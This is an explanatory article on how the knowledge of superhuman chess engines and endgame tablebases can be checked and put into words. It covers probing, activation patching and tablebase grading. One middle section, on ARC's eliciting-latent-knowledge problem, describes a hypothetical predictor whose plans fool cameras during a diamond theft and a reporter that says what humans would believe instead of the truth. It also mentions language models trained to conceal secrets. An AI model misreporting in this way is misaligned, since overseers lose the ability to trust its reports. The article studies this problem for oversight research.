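# Game engines and scientific models that know things people do not, and how that knowledge can be checked and put into words

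## What it means for a machine to know more than its judges

A narrowly superhuman system beats every human expert at one kind of task and does little else. Chess and Go programs are the oldest examples, and models that predict the shapes of proteins or read medical images are newer ones. The knowledge gap between such a system and the people who judge its work is the set of questions that the system gets right and its judges get wrong or cannot answer. This gap makes checking difficult, because people have to assess answers they could not have produced. It also makes the system a possible source of new knowledge, if anyone can work out the reasons for its answers. AI safety researchers study the gap because they expect that people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

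### One chess position

A chess position from a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, shows this kind of gap. White is to make the 37th move, with a queen and rooks ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5), according to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row on its way to the other side of the board. The move takes pressure off the black king, and the plan is slow enough to give Black time to prepare, yet the researchers describe it as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that a grandmaster with limited time for analysis missed the idea and chose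 Rxh5, thinking it was White's only way to reach equality.

For a position like this, an engine outputs a probability for each legal move, a score, and a principal variation, which is the sequence of best moves it predicts for both sides. The score may be a chance of winning, drawing and losing or a number in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). For the queen move, the 2023 paper gives a line of fifteen moves, counting both players, that begins 37.Qc1 Kg7 38.Re1 Qe5 and ends with the verdict "White is better". A strong player who follows the line to its end can see some of what White gains, because the last knight move attacks a rook and uncovers an attack on the black queen.

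The output contains no explanation of why the attack on h5 leads nowhere, or of which features of the position should make a player think of switching sides. The description of the plan as a regrouping comes from the researchers, who warn that their explanations may miss some of its depth. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call modern engines "silent experts" because they don't give reasons for their moves.

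### How a self-taught game network works

AlphaZero learned chess without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a neural network with random settings. The network takes a position *s* and returns two things:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

The policy **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value *v* estimates the result on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw is 0 and a win is +1.

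The program chooses a move by running a tree search, which examines possible continuations, rather than by simply playing the move with the highest probability. Each simulated game starts from the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that the policy rates as likely, that have led to high values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the position there, and the program includes that value in the average for every move on the path. After many simulations, the number of visits to each candidate move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, which usually favours stronger moves than the policy alone does.

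Training uses this difference. The program plays against itself, choosing its moves by search, and records the final result *z* of each game. It then adjusts the network to make the following quantity small:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the game's actual result. The second pulls the policy towards the search results, so that the next search starts from a better first guess and reaches further. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish, the conventional engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that much of its strength came from how well the network guided the search.

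Players and programs are compared by Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The difference *d* between two ratings predicts the stronger side's expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish. It won 28 and drew 72, which is a score of 64 out of 100 when each draw counts as half a point. A rating difference of 100 points gives an expected score of *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64, so the match corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Draws are so common in high-level chess that they can keep the rating gap small even when one side never loses. A rating summarises results over whole games, so it gives good reason to trust an engine in general but does not establish that any single judgement, such as the one about Qc1, is correct.

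Such a judgement may be knowledge or only fast calculation. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They count the last two as superhuman knowledge, and their best-known example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. In practice the sources are hard to separate, because AlphaZero's choice of move depends on both its network and its search. What the search finds may be spread over thousands of positions and appear nowhere in the network's response to the position where it started. Still, a network can hold a lot by itself. Bhaskar and colleagues use one from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search.

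### Looking inside with a probe

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In AlphaZero, the last layer before the policy and value parts separate produces 16,384 unlabeled activations for each position. A linear probe is a simple way to find out what they contain. A researcher records the activations **z** for positions with a known property, such as whether White still has both bishops, and fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w** · **z** + *b* predicts the property. If the formula also works on positions that were not used to fit it, the property can be read from a weighted sum of the activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts this way from a network that had never seen a human game.

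A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Schut and colleagues separately altered the activations and checked whether the chosen moves changed. A probe also needs labels from people or from programs that people wrote, so it can detect only properties that someone already knows how to label.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

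Latent knowledge is information that a system contains and uses internally but does not state in its outputs. Gerlach's announcement of a *Talk by Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center* gives the example of a video model, which may compute the positions and speeds of objects to help predict the next frame, even though it outputs only frames.

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the problem of getting at such information in December 2021, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes a hypothetical model, the predictor, that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show after a given series of actions. A planning program then looks for actions whose forecast looks good to people, but some of those actions look good only because they interfere with the cameras. In the standard example, the cameras watch a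 diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond after rigging the cameras to keep showing it. The predictor may well have to represent the theft to forecast the picture correctly, but the forecast itself still shows the diamond on its pedestal.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter: a model, or part of one, that answers questions in language from another system's internal state. People write questions about scenes they can judge for themselves, supply the answers, and train the reporter to match them. The difficulty is that two quite different reporters would do this equally well. A direct translator says what the predictor's internal state represents as true. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that. As long as the people who supply the answers are right, the two agree on every training question. They separate only where people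 are wrong, which is where a reporter would be most useful. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers to the question whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and deceives the camera | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

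Asking more questions of the same sort does not help, because both reporters answer them all correctly. Training may not favour the honest reporter, the direct translator, which has to convert the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies this conversion as the core difficulty. If the predictor's concepts are strange enough, imitating a human viewer could be simpler and faster to compute, and training might produce a reporter that does that instead.

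Early in 2022 ARC offered prizes for training methods that would avoid this outcome. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One group of entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, because a human simulator gives the same answer in both rows of the table. ARC replied that a bad reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the picture, so its answers would vary but have nothing to do with the truth.

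Another proposal considers a series of thefts in which the thief puts a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. Eventually the screen goes up too fast for any frame to show it. The human simulator abruptly changes its answer at that attempt, whereas the direct translator treats it much like the one before, so a penalty on sudden changes ought to favour the translator. ARC objected that the predictor's state may not change smoothly either. If it stores facts as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes.

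These exchanges concern what training could produce in an unfavourable case. It takes an experiment to find out which reporter training actually produces. The experiment needs questions on which the truth differs from what the judges believe, and the experimenters have to know both.

### Gaps that people build and gaps that arise by themselves

Experimenters can create such questions by giving a model information that the judges do not see, or by training it on labels that are false under certain conditions, so that what it says differs from what it has learned. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes language models trained to know but conceal a secret word, a hidden instruction or the user's gender. Researchers build such models largely because naturally occurring cases of withheld knowledge are limited, a shortage that Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in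 *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

A built gap is very useful in practice because the experimenter knows the hidden answer. But that answer is something people already knew and could put into words, so the test leaves out the difficulty ARC considered central, translating from unfamiliar concepts. The answer may also be poorly hidden. Finke and colleagues point out that if a few turns of prompting bring it out, success is weak evidence of how the same method would fare on a more capable model.

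A natural gap arises when training makes a system better than people. Nobody put the knowledge behind Qc1 into AlphaZero or trained the program to hide it. The program has no output in which it could state the reason for the move. Studying it is therefore different from studying a model that keeps a secret. AlphaZero is closer to ARC's predictor, which produces forecasts and conceals nothing.

The interest in using natural gaps for practice goes back to a proposal that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published some months before she co-wrote the ARC report. She argued that researchers should not wait for systems that surpass people at everything. They could already practise on models that were superhuman at something, by trying to draw out a model's full ability when its overseers could not fully assess its work. Her examples were language models such as GPT-3, which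 OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about illness and could probably give better health advice than strangers on a web forum, but by default it tended to write what such a stranger might write. For testing she suggested "sandwiching", which uses a model that knows more than one group of people and less than another. Researchers help the first group supervise the model, and the second group checks the outcome but contributes no knowledge to the training.

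By "superhuman", Cotra meant better than some large group, such as paid online workers. GPT-3 was hardly narrow, since it had a similar edge over the average person in many subjects. She knew that game programs were superhuman in the full sense but deliberately left them out. She reasoned that wins and losses in Go already provide a training signal that brings out everything the program can do. This is a fair point about playing, but it doesn't apply to explaining, because a win or loss doesn't show whether a sentence about a position is true. However, a system that surpasses all experts removes the upper half of the sandwich, the better-informed people, so the check has to come from somewhere else.

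A natural gap is useful for testing reporters only if it meets four conditions. First, the gap must be real. On enough questions for a fair comparison, the system must be right while its judges are wrong or unable to answer, and the judges must fail because they lack knowledge, not because they need a few more minutes. Second, there must be ground truth, a source of correct answers that depends on neither the system nor its human judges. If the answer key came from the system itself, every mistake it made would count as superior knowledge, and a reporter that repeated the mistake would get full marks.

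The questions also have to use concepts that the system and its judges share. Any chess player understands the question of whether White can force a win, even in positions where no player can answer it, so there is a human belief for a simulator to imitate and a truth for a translator to state. If people have no concept for a feature of the position, there is no belief to imitate and no truth to state. Finally, the system needs a reporter, a part that answers questions about its internal state. A network that returns only move probabilities and a score makes no statements about that state, so someone has to add a reporter, as researchers have proposed for board games.

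## Chess endgame databases: perfect answers without reasons

An endgame database, or tablebase, gives the exact result of every chess position with only a few pieces left. A computer derives these results from the rules of the game, without relying on any judgment about what makes a position good. Grandmasters and engines such as AlphaZero can misjudge a position, but the results in a correctly computed table are always right. Endgames are therefore a good place to measure how far experts fall short of perfect play and whether they can learn to do better.

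### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers build the tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from the ends of games. The program lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It labels each checkmate as lost for the side to move, at distance 0, and then works backwards with two rules. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. A position is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The distance *d* counts single moves by either side, assuming that the winner hurries and the loser delays:

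won: *d* = 1 + the smallest *d* among the lost positions that the player can hand to the opponent

lost: *d* = 1 + the largest *d* among all the positions that the player can reach

The program applies these rules until it can label no more positions. Any position still unlabeled is a draw, since neither side can force checkmate from it.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and White is to move. The labels work back to this position from two checkmates:

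| White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Lost, 0 | Checkmate |
| c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Lost, 0 | Checkmate |
| c6 | h7 | b8 | White | Won, 1 | The queen goes to b7 |
| c6 | h7 | d8 | White | Won, 1 | The queen goes to d7 |
| c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Lost, 2 | The only legal moves, to b8 and d8, both lose |
| c5 | h7 | c8 | White | Won, 3 | The king goes to c6 |

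A capture or a pawn promotion turns one ending into another, so a program building the table for one ending first needs the tables for the endings it can turn into. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site Lichess, gives an example with eight pieces: king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. Promotions from this ending can lead to 175 other eight-piece endings, and the program has to solve them all. If it considered only promotions to a queen, it would need only eight, but it would get some positions wrong.

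Builders check a finished table by comparing each label with the labels of the positions one move later. They can also write a second program and see whether it agrees. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, did this for king and rook against king. The new program found 175,168 legal positions with the stronger side to move, and a longest win of sixteen moves. Its position counts matched an independent public computation, and the longest win matched the figure in Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis.

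Complete tables now exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece set in five months in 2018 on two machines, one running 384 threads, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. The set covers about 420 trillion positions and occupies 18.4 terabytes. In 2025 Lichess and the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky added a partial eight-piece table of 63 tebibytes. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. These make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. Lichess describes a full eight-piece set as "not on the horizon".

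With seven pieces, the longest forced mate takes 549 moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position that takes 584 moves just to reach mate or a simpler won ending. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some earlier record wins and concluded that they would baffle a grandmaster as much as a beginner.

### Two bishops against a knight

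The tables also proved experts wrong about endings they had studied for generations. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight near a corner seemed able to hold out against a king and two bishops. Players call such a setup a fortress. John Roycroft, editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, showed in 1972 that the bishops could force the defender out of that corner, but he could not rule out a similar fortress in another corner.

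Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, answered the question with a database in the early 1980s. It showed that the bishops win from the Kling and Horwitz position and from almost every other position in the ending, except for some short draws. EG reported that the win can take up to 66 moves without a capture.

That conflicted with the fifty-move rule, which lets either player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In 1988 the world chess federation, FIDE, extended the limit to 75 moves for this ending and several others in which databases had found long wins. It withdrew the exceptions in 1992. Some wins in the tables therefore don't count in a tournament game, and players call them "cursed wins". In correspondence chess, however, players have been able to claim a result from the tables since 2014, whatever the move count.

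Experts also misjudged single moves, even when they had time to analyse. ChessBase has an annotated queen ending from a game between Leonid Shamkovich and Heinz Wirthensohn. Shamkovich and another grandmaster, Pal Benko, both gave White's 82nd move an exclamation mark, but Thompson's database showed that the move throws away the win and that only three king moves would have kept it. The annotator explains that the queen had more scope where it was and that the king moves free a useful square. The annotator had to supply these reasons because the database gives only results and distances.

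### Walter Browne plays the database

Thompson had measured the gap more directly in the 1970s. He gave his chess program Belle a table for king and queen against king and rook, an ending that the queen's side should win, and Belle defended with the rook against Walter Browne, one of the strongest American grandmasters. With perfect play, the queen's side can give mate in at most 35 moves, so Browne should have been able to win well within the fifty-move limit. According to *Browne v Belle*, by the Chess.com user DavidMMIX, he conceded a draw after 45 moves.

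Rubery's newspaper column, *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, recounts that Browne prepared for a rematch and won it by capturing the rook on move 50. DavidMMIX describes the last sixteen moves as a repeated use of zugzwang, a situation in which any move a player makes worsens their position. So a strong player could learn enough to beat the database's defence, though far more slowly than perfect play would.

Two games by one player are a small sample, but they show a gap in knowledge of method. Browne already knew that the queen could force a win and had to learn how. With the two bishops, experts had been wrong about the result itself.

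Databases later made it possible to do this for very large numbers of games. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) took positions from recorded games that had few enough pieces for the tables to cover, and counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the result the player could force. Amateurs often blundered in these positions, and even the world's best players did so at a rate well above zero.

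### Turning tables into rules

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued that machines should not only give correct answers but also express what they know in concepts within the range of what people can remember and apply, which he called the "human window". A chess program can find the right move by looking it up in a huge database or by calculating a huge number of continuations, but people can do neither. Michie thought that without such concepts, nobody could follow a machine's decisions or take over from it, in industrial control systems as well as in chess.

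An expert can draw concepts out of endgame tables by studying them. The English grandmaster John Nunn did this for three books, on rook endings, pawnless endings, and endings with bishops and knights. For queen against rook, he describes a "third-rank defence" as especially useful in practice. The database guarantees the result of any line he takes from it, but he relied on his own judgement to choose what to emphasise and what general advice to give.

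Sadikov and Bratko (2006) tried to automate part of the work. *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* describes their method, which divides an ending into stages with different objectives and learns a formula for scoring positions in each stage. A search program then uses these formulas to choose moves. They applied the method to endings including queen against rook. They wanted play that reached its goals reliably, as a human expert's does, even if it took longer than the database's.

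Their research group then turned to checkmating with a bishop and a knight, which can take 33 moves, and even grandmasters have failed to do it. *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames*, by Guid, Možina and colleagues, describes the problem in terms close to Michie's. The rules of chess determine how to force mate, but working it out from them takes too much calculation, and the full solution is too long to memorise. A short list of intermediate goals is easier to use than the rules or the full solution.

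A teacher and a program together produced eleven if-then rules. Each rule gives a goal that the player can reach within a fixed number of moves, such as taking squares away from the enemy king. The tutoring program uses search to check whether a student's move still achieves the goal. The group found that the rules lead to mate within fifty moves, even when the player takes the slowest route to each goal.

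That result shows that the rules are sound, but it doesn't measure how well people learn from them. A pilot experiment with students and a review by chess trainers were both favourable, but the 2013 description of the tutor leaves a proper evaluation of its educational effect to future work.

Written strategies can be hard to check, too. The mathematician Wästlund discusses the bishop-and-knight mate on boards larger than eight by eight. He finds an earlier solution difficult to verify because, for example, it has the knight "approach" without making clear where it should go. Václav Kotěšovec has computed tables that give exact distances to mate on boards of up to 24 by 24, but a sound written strategy could also work on boards that nobody has computed.

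### How neural engines score

The same tables can be used to grade an engine that learned by playing itself. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, whose design follows AlphaZero's, on three- and four-piece endings. They used only positions in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it did, so a slow win was as good as a fast one.

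They compared an early network, after 60 training updates, with a much stronger later one. Each chose moves first by its policy alone and then with a tree search of 400 simulations. Added up over the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, the mistake rates were:

| Network | Policy alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, none of them in three-piece endings. Without search, it did worse at distances from mate that few positions share, which fits the idea that it learned common situations better than rare ones. Search usually corrected the network's mistakes, but not always quickly. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws, but Leela ranked the drawing move first until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

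*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the test to samples of five-piece endings, and the engines made more mistakes. Without search, Leela erred in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%. The researchers had set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, so Stockfish was not playing at full strength.

In endings with a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, although human players rarely miss a chance to capture it. In four endings where the engines had differed clearly, searching up to 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes.

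*Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela's network struggles particularly with zugzwang, where the result depends on which side has to move, as it does when a player needs to lose a turn. In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela overlooked a forced mate in five moves that a conventional engine's search would typically find almost at once.

More recent evidence suggests that engines' remaining errors matter little in ordinary games, though they can be large in unusual positions. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a forum thread from February 2026, one participant posted the results of 50,000 games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The tables added about one Elo point, less than the margin of error. But ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* shows a position that an engine running at full speed rates as only slightly better for Black, although the eight-piece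 table proves it is a win for Black.

### Storing results and knowing things

It is debatable whether a table knows anything. Unlike any expert, it is never wrong about the positions it covers, but it contains nothing that would help with a position that has one more piece. It also has no latent knowledge, because it contains only the results it gives out. Leela's strong network, by contrast, chose correctly without search in more than 99.7% of the four-piece positions, using the same weights that it uses for the rest of the game. It must have learned regularities that hold across many positions, and a person would want to learn those.

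Still, people can learn more from a table than the answer to one position. Researchers have used tables to list every mutual zugzwang, a position in which whichever player has to move is worse off for it, in endings with up to five pieces. Nobody built that concept into the tables, so a person had to supply it and then search for examples.

Garrido Merchán tried to replace the table with a neural network that would take less space. A language model set every weight by reasoning from the rules of chess, without training data. The network for king and rook against king never chose an illegal move, and it gave mate in 84.9% of the positions where one move was enough. But it gave mate in only 0.57% of full games against an opponent who always picked the most awkward reply. The network for king and queen did so in 9.13% of games, while a network that held a copy of the table played perfectly.

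Good play is still possible without a table. Beginners learn both mates from a few sentences of instruction, but they also look a move or two ahead, which these networks could not do. The bishop-and-knight rules likewise give a goal, and the player has to find the moves that reach it.

When a table is used to check other systems, its independence matters more than whether it understands anything. No player's judgement goes into it, so researchers can use it to grade grandmasters and engines by the same standard, and could also use it as the answer key when testing whether a reporter is truthful. However, according to the same 2026 forum thread, Stockfish's networks learned partly from tablebase data, so their agreement with a table is not separate evidence that the table is right.

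Tables also cover only a small part of chess. According to slides from the University of Alberta (2024), neither people nor computers know what perfect play is in openings and middlegames. The position with the queen move from the AlphaZero study still has most of its pieces, far too many for any table. Tables can't cover most of Go either, where some researchers have challenged themselves to know everything that the best engine knows.

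## Finding human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can't check AlphaZero's judgement of a position with most of its pieces on the board against a table of solved positions, but they can look at how its network represents the position. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a search in the network for ideas that chess players already have names for, such as king safety and material (the total worth of a side's pieces). Nobody taught AlphaZero these ideas, but if its network contains them, people have some hope of following what it does. The team came mostly from DeepMind and Google and included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

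### Turning chess ideas into numbers

A probe needs a number for each idea in each position. The team took many of these numbers from Stockfish 8, an older version of the conventional engine, whose evaluation combines hand-written terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They also wrote 116 functions, most of which test for a narrow condition, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once.

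The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase's archive of human play and removed duplicate positions. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and kept another 30,000 for the final test. For a concept with the value *c*ₙ in position *n*, they looked for weights **w** and a constant *b* that make this quantity small:

(1/*N*) Σ (**w** · **z**ₙ + *b* − *c*ₙ)² + λ(‖**w**‖₁ + |*b*|)

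Here **z**ₙ holds one layer's activations, and *N* is the number of positions. The first part is the probe's average squared error. The second part adds up the sizes of the weights, which penalizes the probe for each activation it uses, so most weights end up at zero. This keeps the probe simple, whereas a more flexible one might compute the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network. For yes-or-no concepts, the team also passed the weighted sum through a function that turns it into a probability.

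They scored each probe on the test positions:

*r*² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) / (the total squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe gets 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that coin-flipping gets 0.

AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and the team saved copies of it over the course of a million training steps. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer of each copy, then plotted the results for each concept by training time and network depth.

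A high score could mean only that a concept is easy to compute from the board, so the team also probed the network's raw input (the encoded board) and the activations of an untrained network. A network can only rearrange the information in its input, not add to it, but rearranging can make a concept easier to pick out with something as simple as a weighted sum. The comparison with the raw input measures how much easier the network has made it.

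### Which concepts the probes found

In many of the maps, scores are low for the raw input and the untrained network, and stay low until about 32,000 training steps, when they start to rise quickly. In the trained network, these scores climb through the early layers and level off by about the tenth. For Stockfish's total score, which sums up the whole position, *r*² was above 0.75 after ten layers in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps.

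The probes also predicted well whether a player can capture the opposing queen and whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move. The score for the mate threat rose through the whole network. Because such a threat depends on the opponent's possible next move, the researchers took this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead, even without its tree search.

A probe can read some concepts, such as the number of pieces each side has, directly from the raw input, but the difference in material between the two sides became predictable only after the network was trained.

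Other concepts scored poorly, especially those about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* suggests the method may be partly responsible. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a pawn concept may be spread over many activations, while the penalty on weights favours probes that use few. Stockfish's score for threats was also hard to predict, perhaps because it includes a judgement of how much each threat matters, and AlphaZero may weigh threats differently. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing from AlphaZero.

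The threats score and some measures of material were easiest to predict from early layers and became harder to predict from later ones. The network may use this information for a later calculation and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

The probe's largest errors included twelve positions where it rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish's formula did. In all twelve, White could take the black queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because Stockfish's search plays the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to allow for the next capture. In these positions, the network probably contained information that Stockfish's formula lacked, and the scoring counted this as a mistake.

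### What AlphaZero learned first

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's own judgement, the team reversed the direction of the regression and predicted the network's value *v* from a list of concept scores **c**:

*v* ≈ tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the same range as the value. When the team used only the differences in piece counts, the weights gave the relative worth of the pieces, and by 128,000 training steps they were close to the piece values that beginners learn. With six broader Stockfish terms, material and space began to predict the value after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps, and their weights began to grow substantially at about 32,000 steps.

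The network learned about openings soon after it learned piece values. For the first 25,000 training steps, it rated all opening moves about equally. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability it gave to Black's four most popular replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%.

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. The researchers measured this variety by entropy, which is higher when choices are spread more evenly. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits, the figure for twenty equally likely moves, to an average of 2.86. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone played 1.e4, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner, while the human record consists mostly of games by fairly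 strong players.

Separate training runs also produced networks that favoured different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four networks gave more than 85% of the probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave as much to the traditional reply, 3...a6. Experts now consider the two replies about equally good, so a strong preference in a single network is not enough to establish that one move is better.

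Kramnik studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. The copy from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which he thought valued pieces only crudely. The 64,000-step copy beat the 32,000-step one by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws, which he attributed mainly to a better understanding of king safety. He found that by 128,000 steps the program was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes took a sacrificed piece and defended. In his account, AlphaZero learned about material before king safety, which matches the regression results.

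He also thought that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term strategy. The team tested this with matches between successive training copies, using one set of tactical openings and one set of strategic ones. The 64,000-step copy led the copy before it by 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the strategic ones. The next copy led the 64,000-step copy by 152 and 123. The differences fit his impression, but the researchers called them circumstantial evidence.

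### Looking without labels

Probes can detect only concepts that people can already label. Most probe scores level off halfway through the network, so the later layers may be selecting moves or computing things that were not probed for. Schut and colleagues object that studying a machine through human concepts limits what people can discover, and they later searched for concepts that people lack.

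The AlphaZero team made a first attempt to find concepts without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates the activations on each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns, here 36 for each layer. Some patterns were easy to interpret. One marked the squares that pieces could reach diagonally, over short distances in earlier layers and longer distances in later ones. Another showed how many opposing pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

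In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) took this much further with a recent network from Leela Chess Zero. Their method is related to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that, without using labels, splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it detected, and wrote a rule to check the guess.

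One feature appeared to mark pieces that a pawn could capture. Of the squares where the feature was active, 97% held such a piece, and the feature was active on 87% of all squares that held one. For a feature that seemed to mark squares where the opposing queen threatened mate, the figures were only 67% and 10%. The method can find a feature that nobody has labelled, but a person still has to recognise what it stands for.

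### Testing whether Leela looks ahead

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept, or a by-product that has no effect on the move. Changing the board is a poor test because changing one chess concept often changes others. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly is more precise but may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play.

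Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found a way to make small, realistic changes. They studied Leela's policy network without Leela's search. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version could not. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the mate, its activations for h4 should affect how strongly it prefers the knight move.

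To test this, the team made a slightly altered copy of each position, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that the solution worked less well. They ran the network on both positions, then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the network gives to that move.

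Patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 at layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's destination naturally matter too. Among the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

The transformer's attention heads move information between squares, and the team found that one head in layer 12 often linked the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

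Together, the interventions and the probe are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it. But they cover only difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and the researchers don't know exactly what algorithm the network has learned.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) traced the effect to the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. He also found signs that the network considers alternative lines, since disrupting the squares of one line often made it choose another. His probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching did not show that those replies had a significant direct effect on the choice of move.

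### Correct moves lost in the last layers

Information can even affect a network's calculation without deciding its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer but not at the end. They repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and found that information about future moves was still present and still had an effect.

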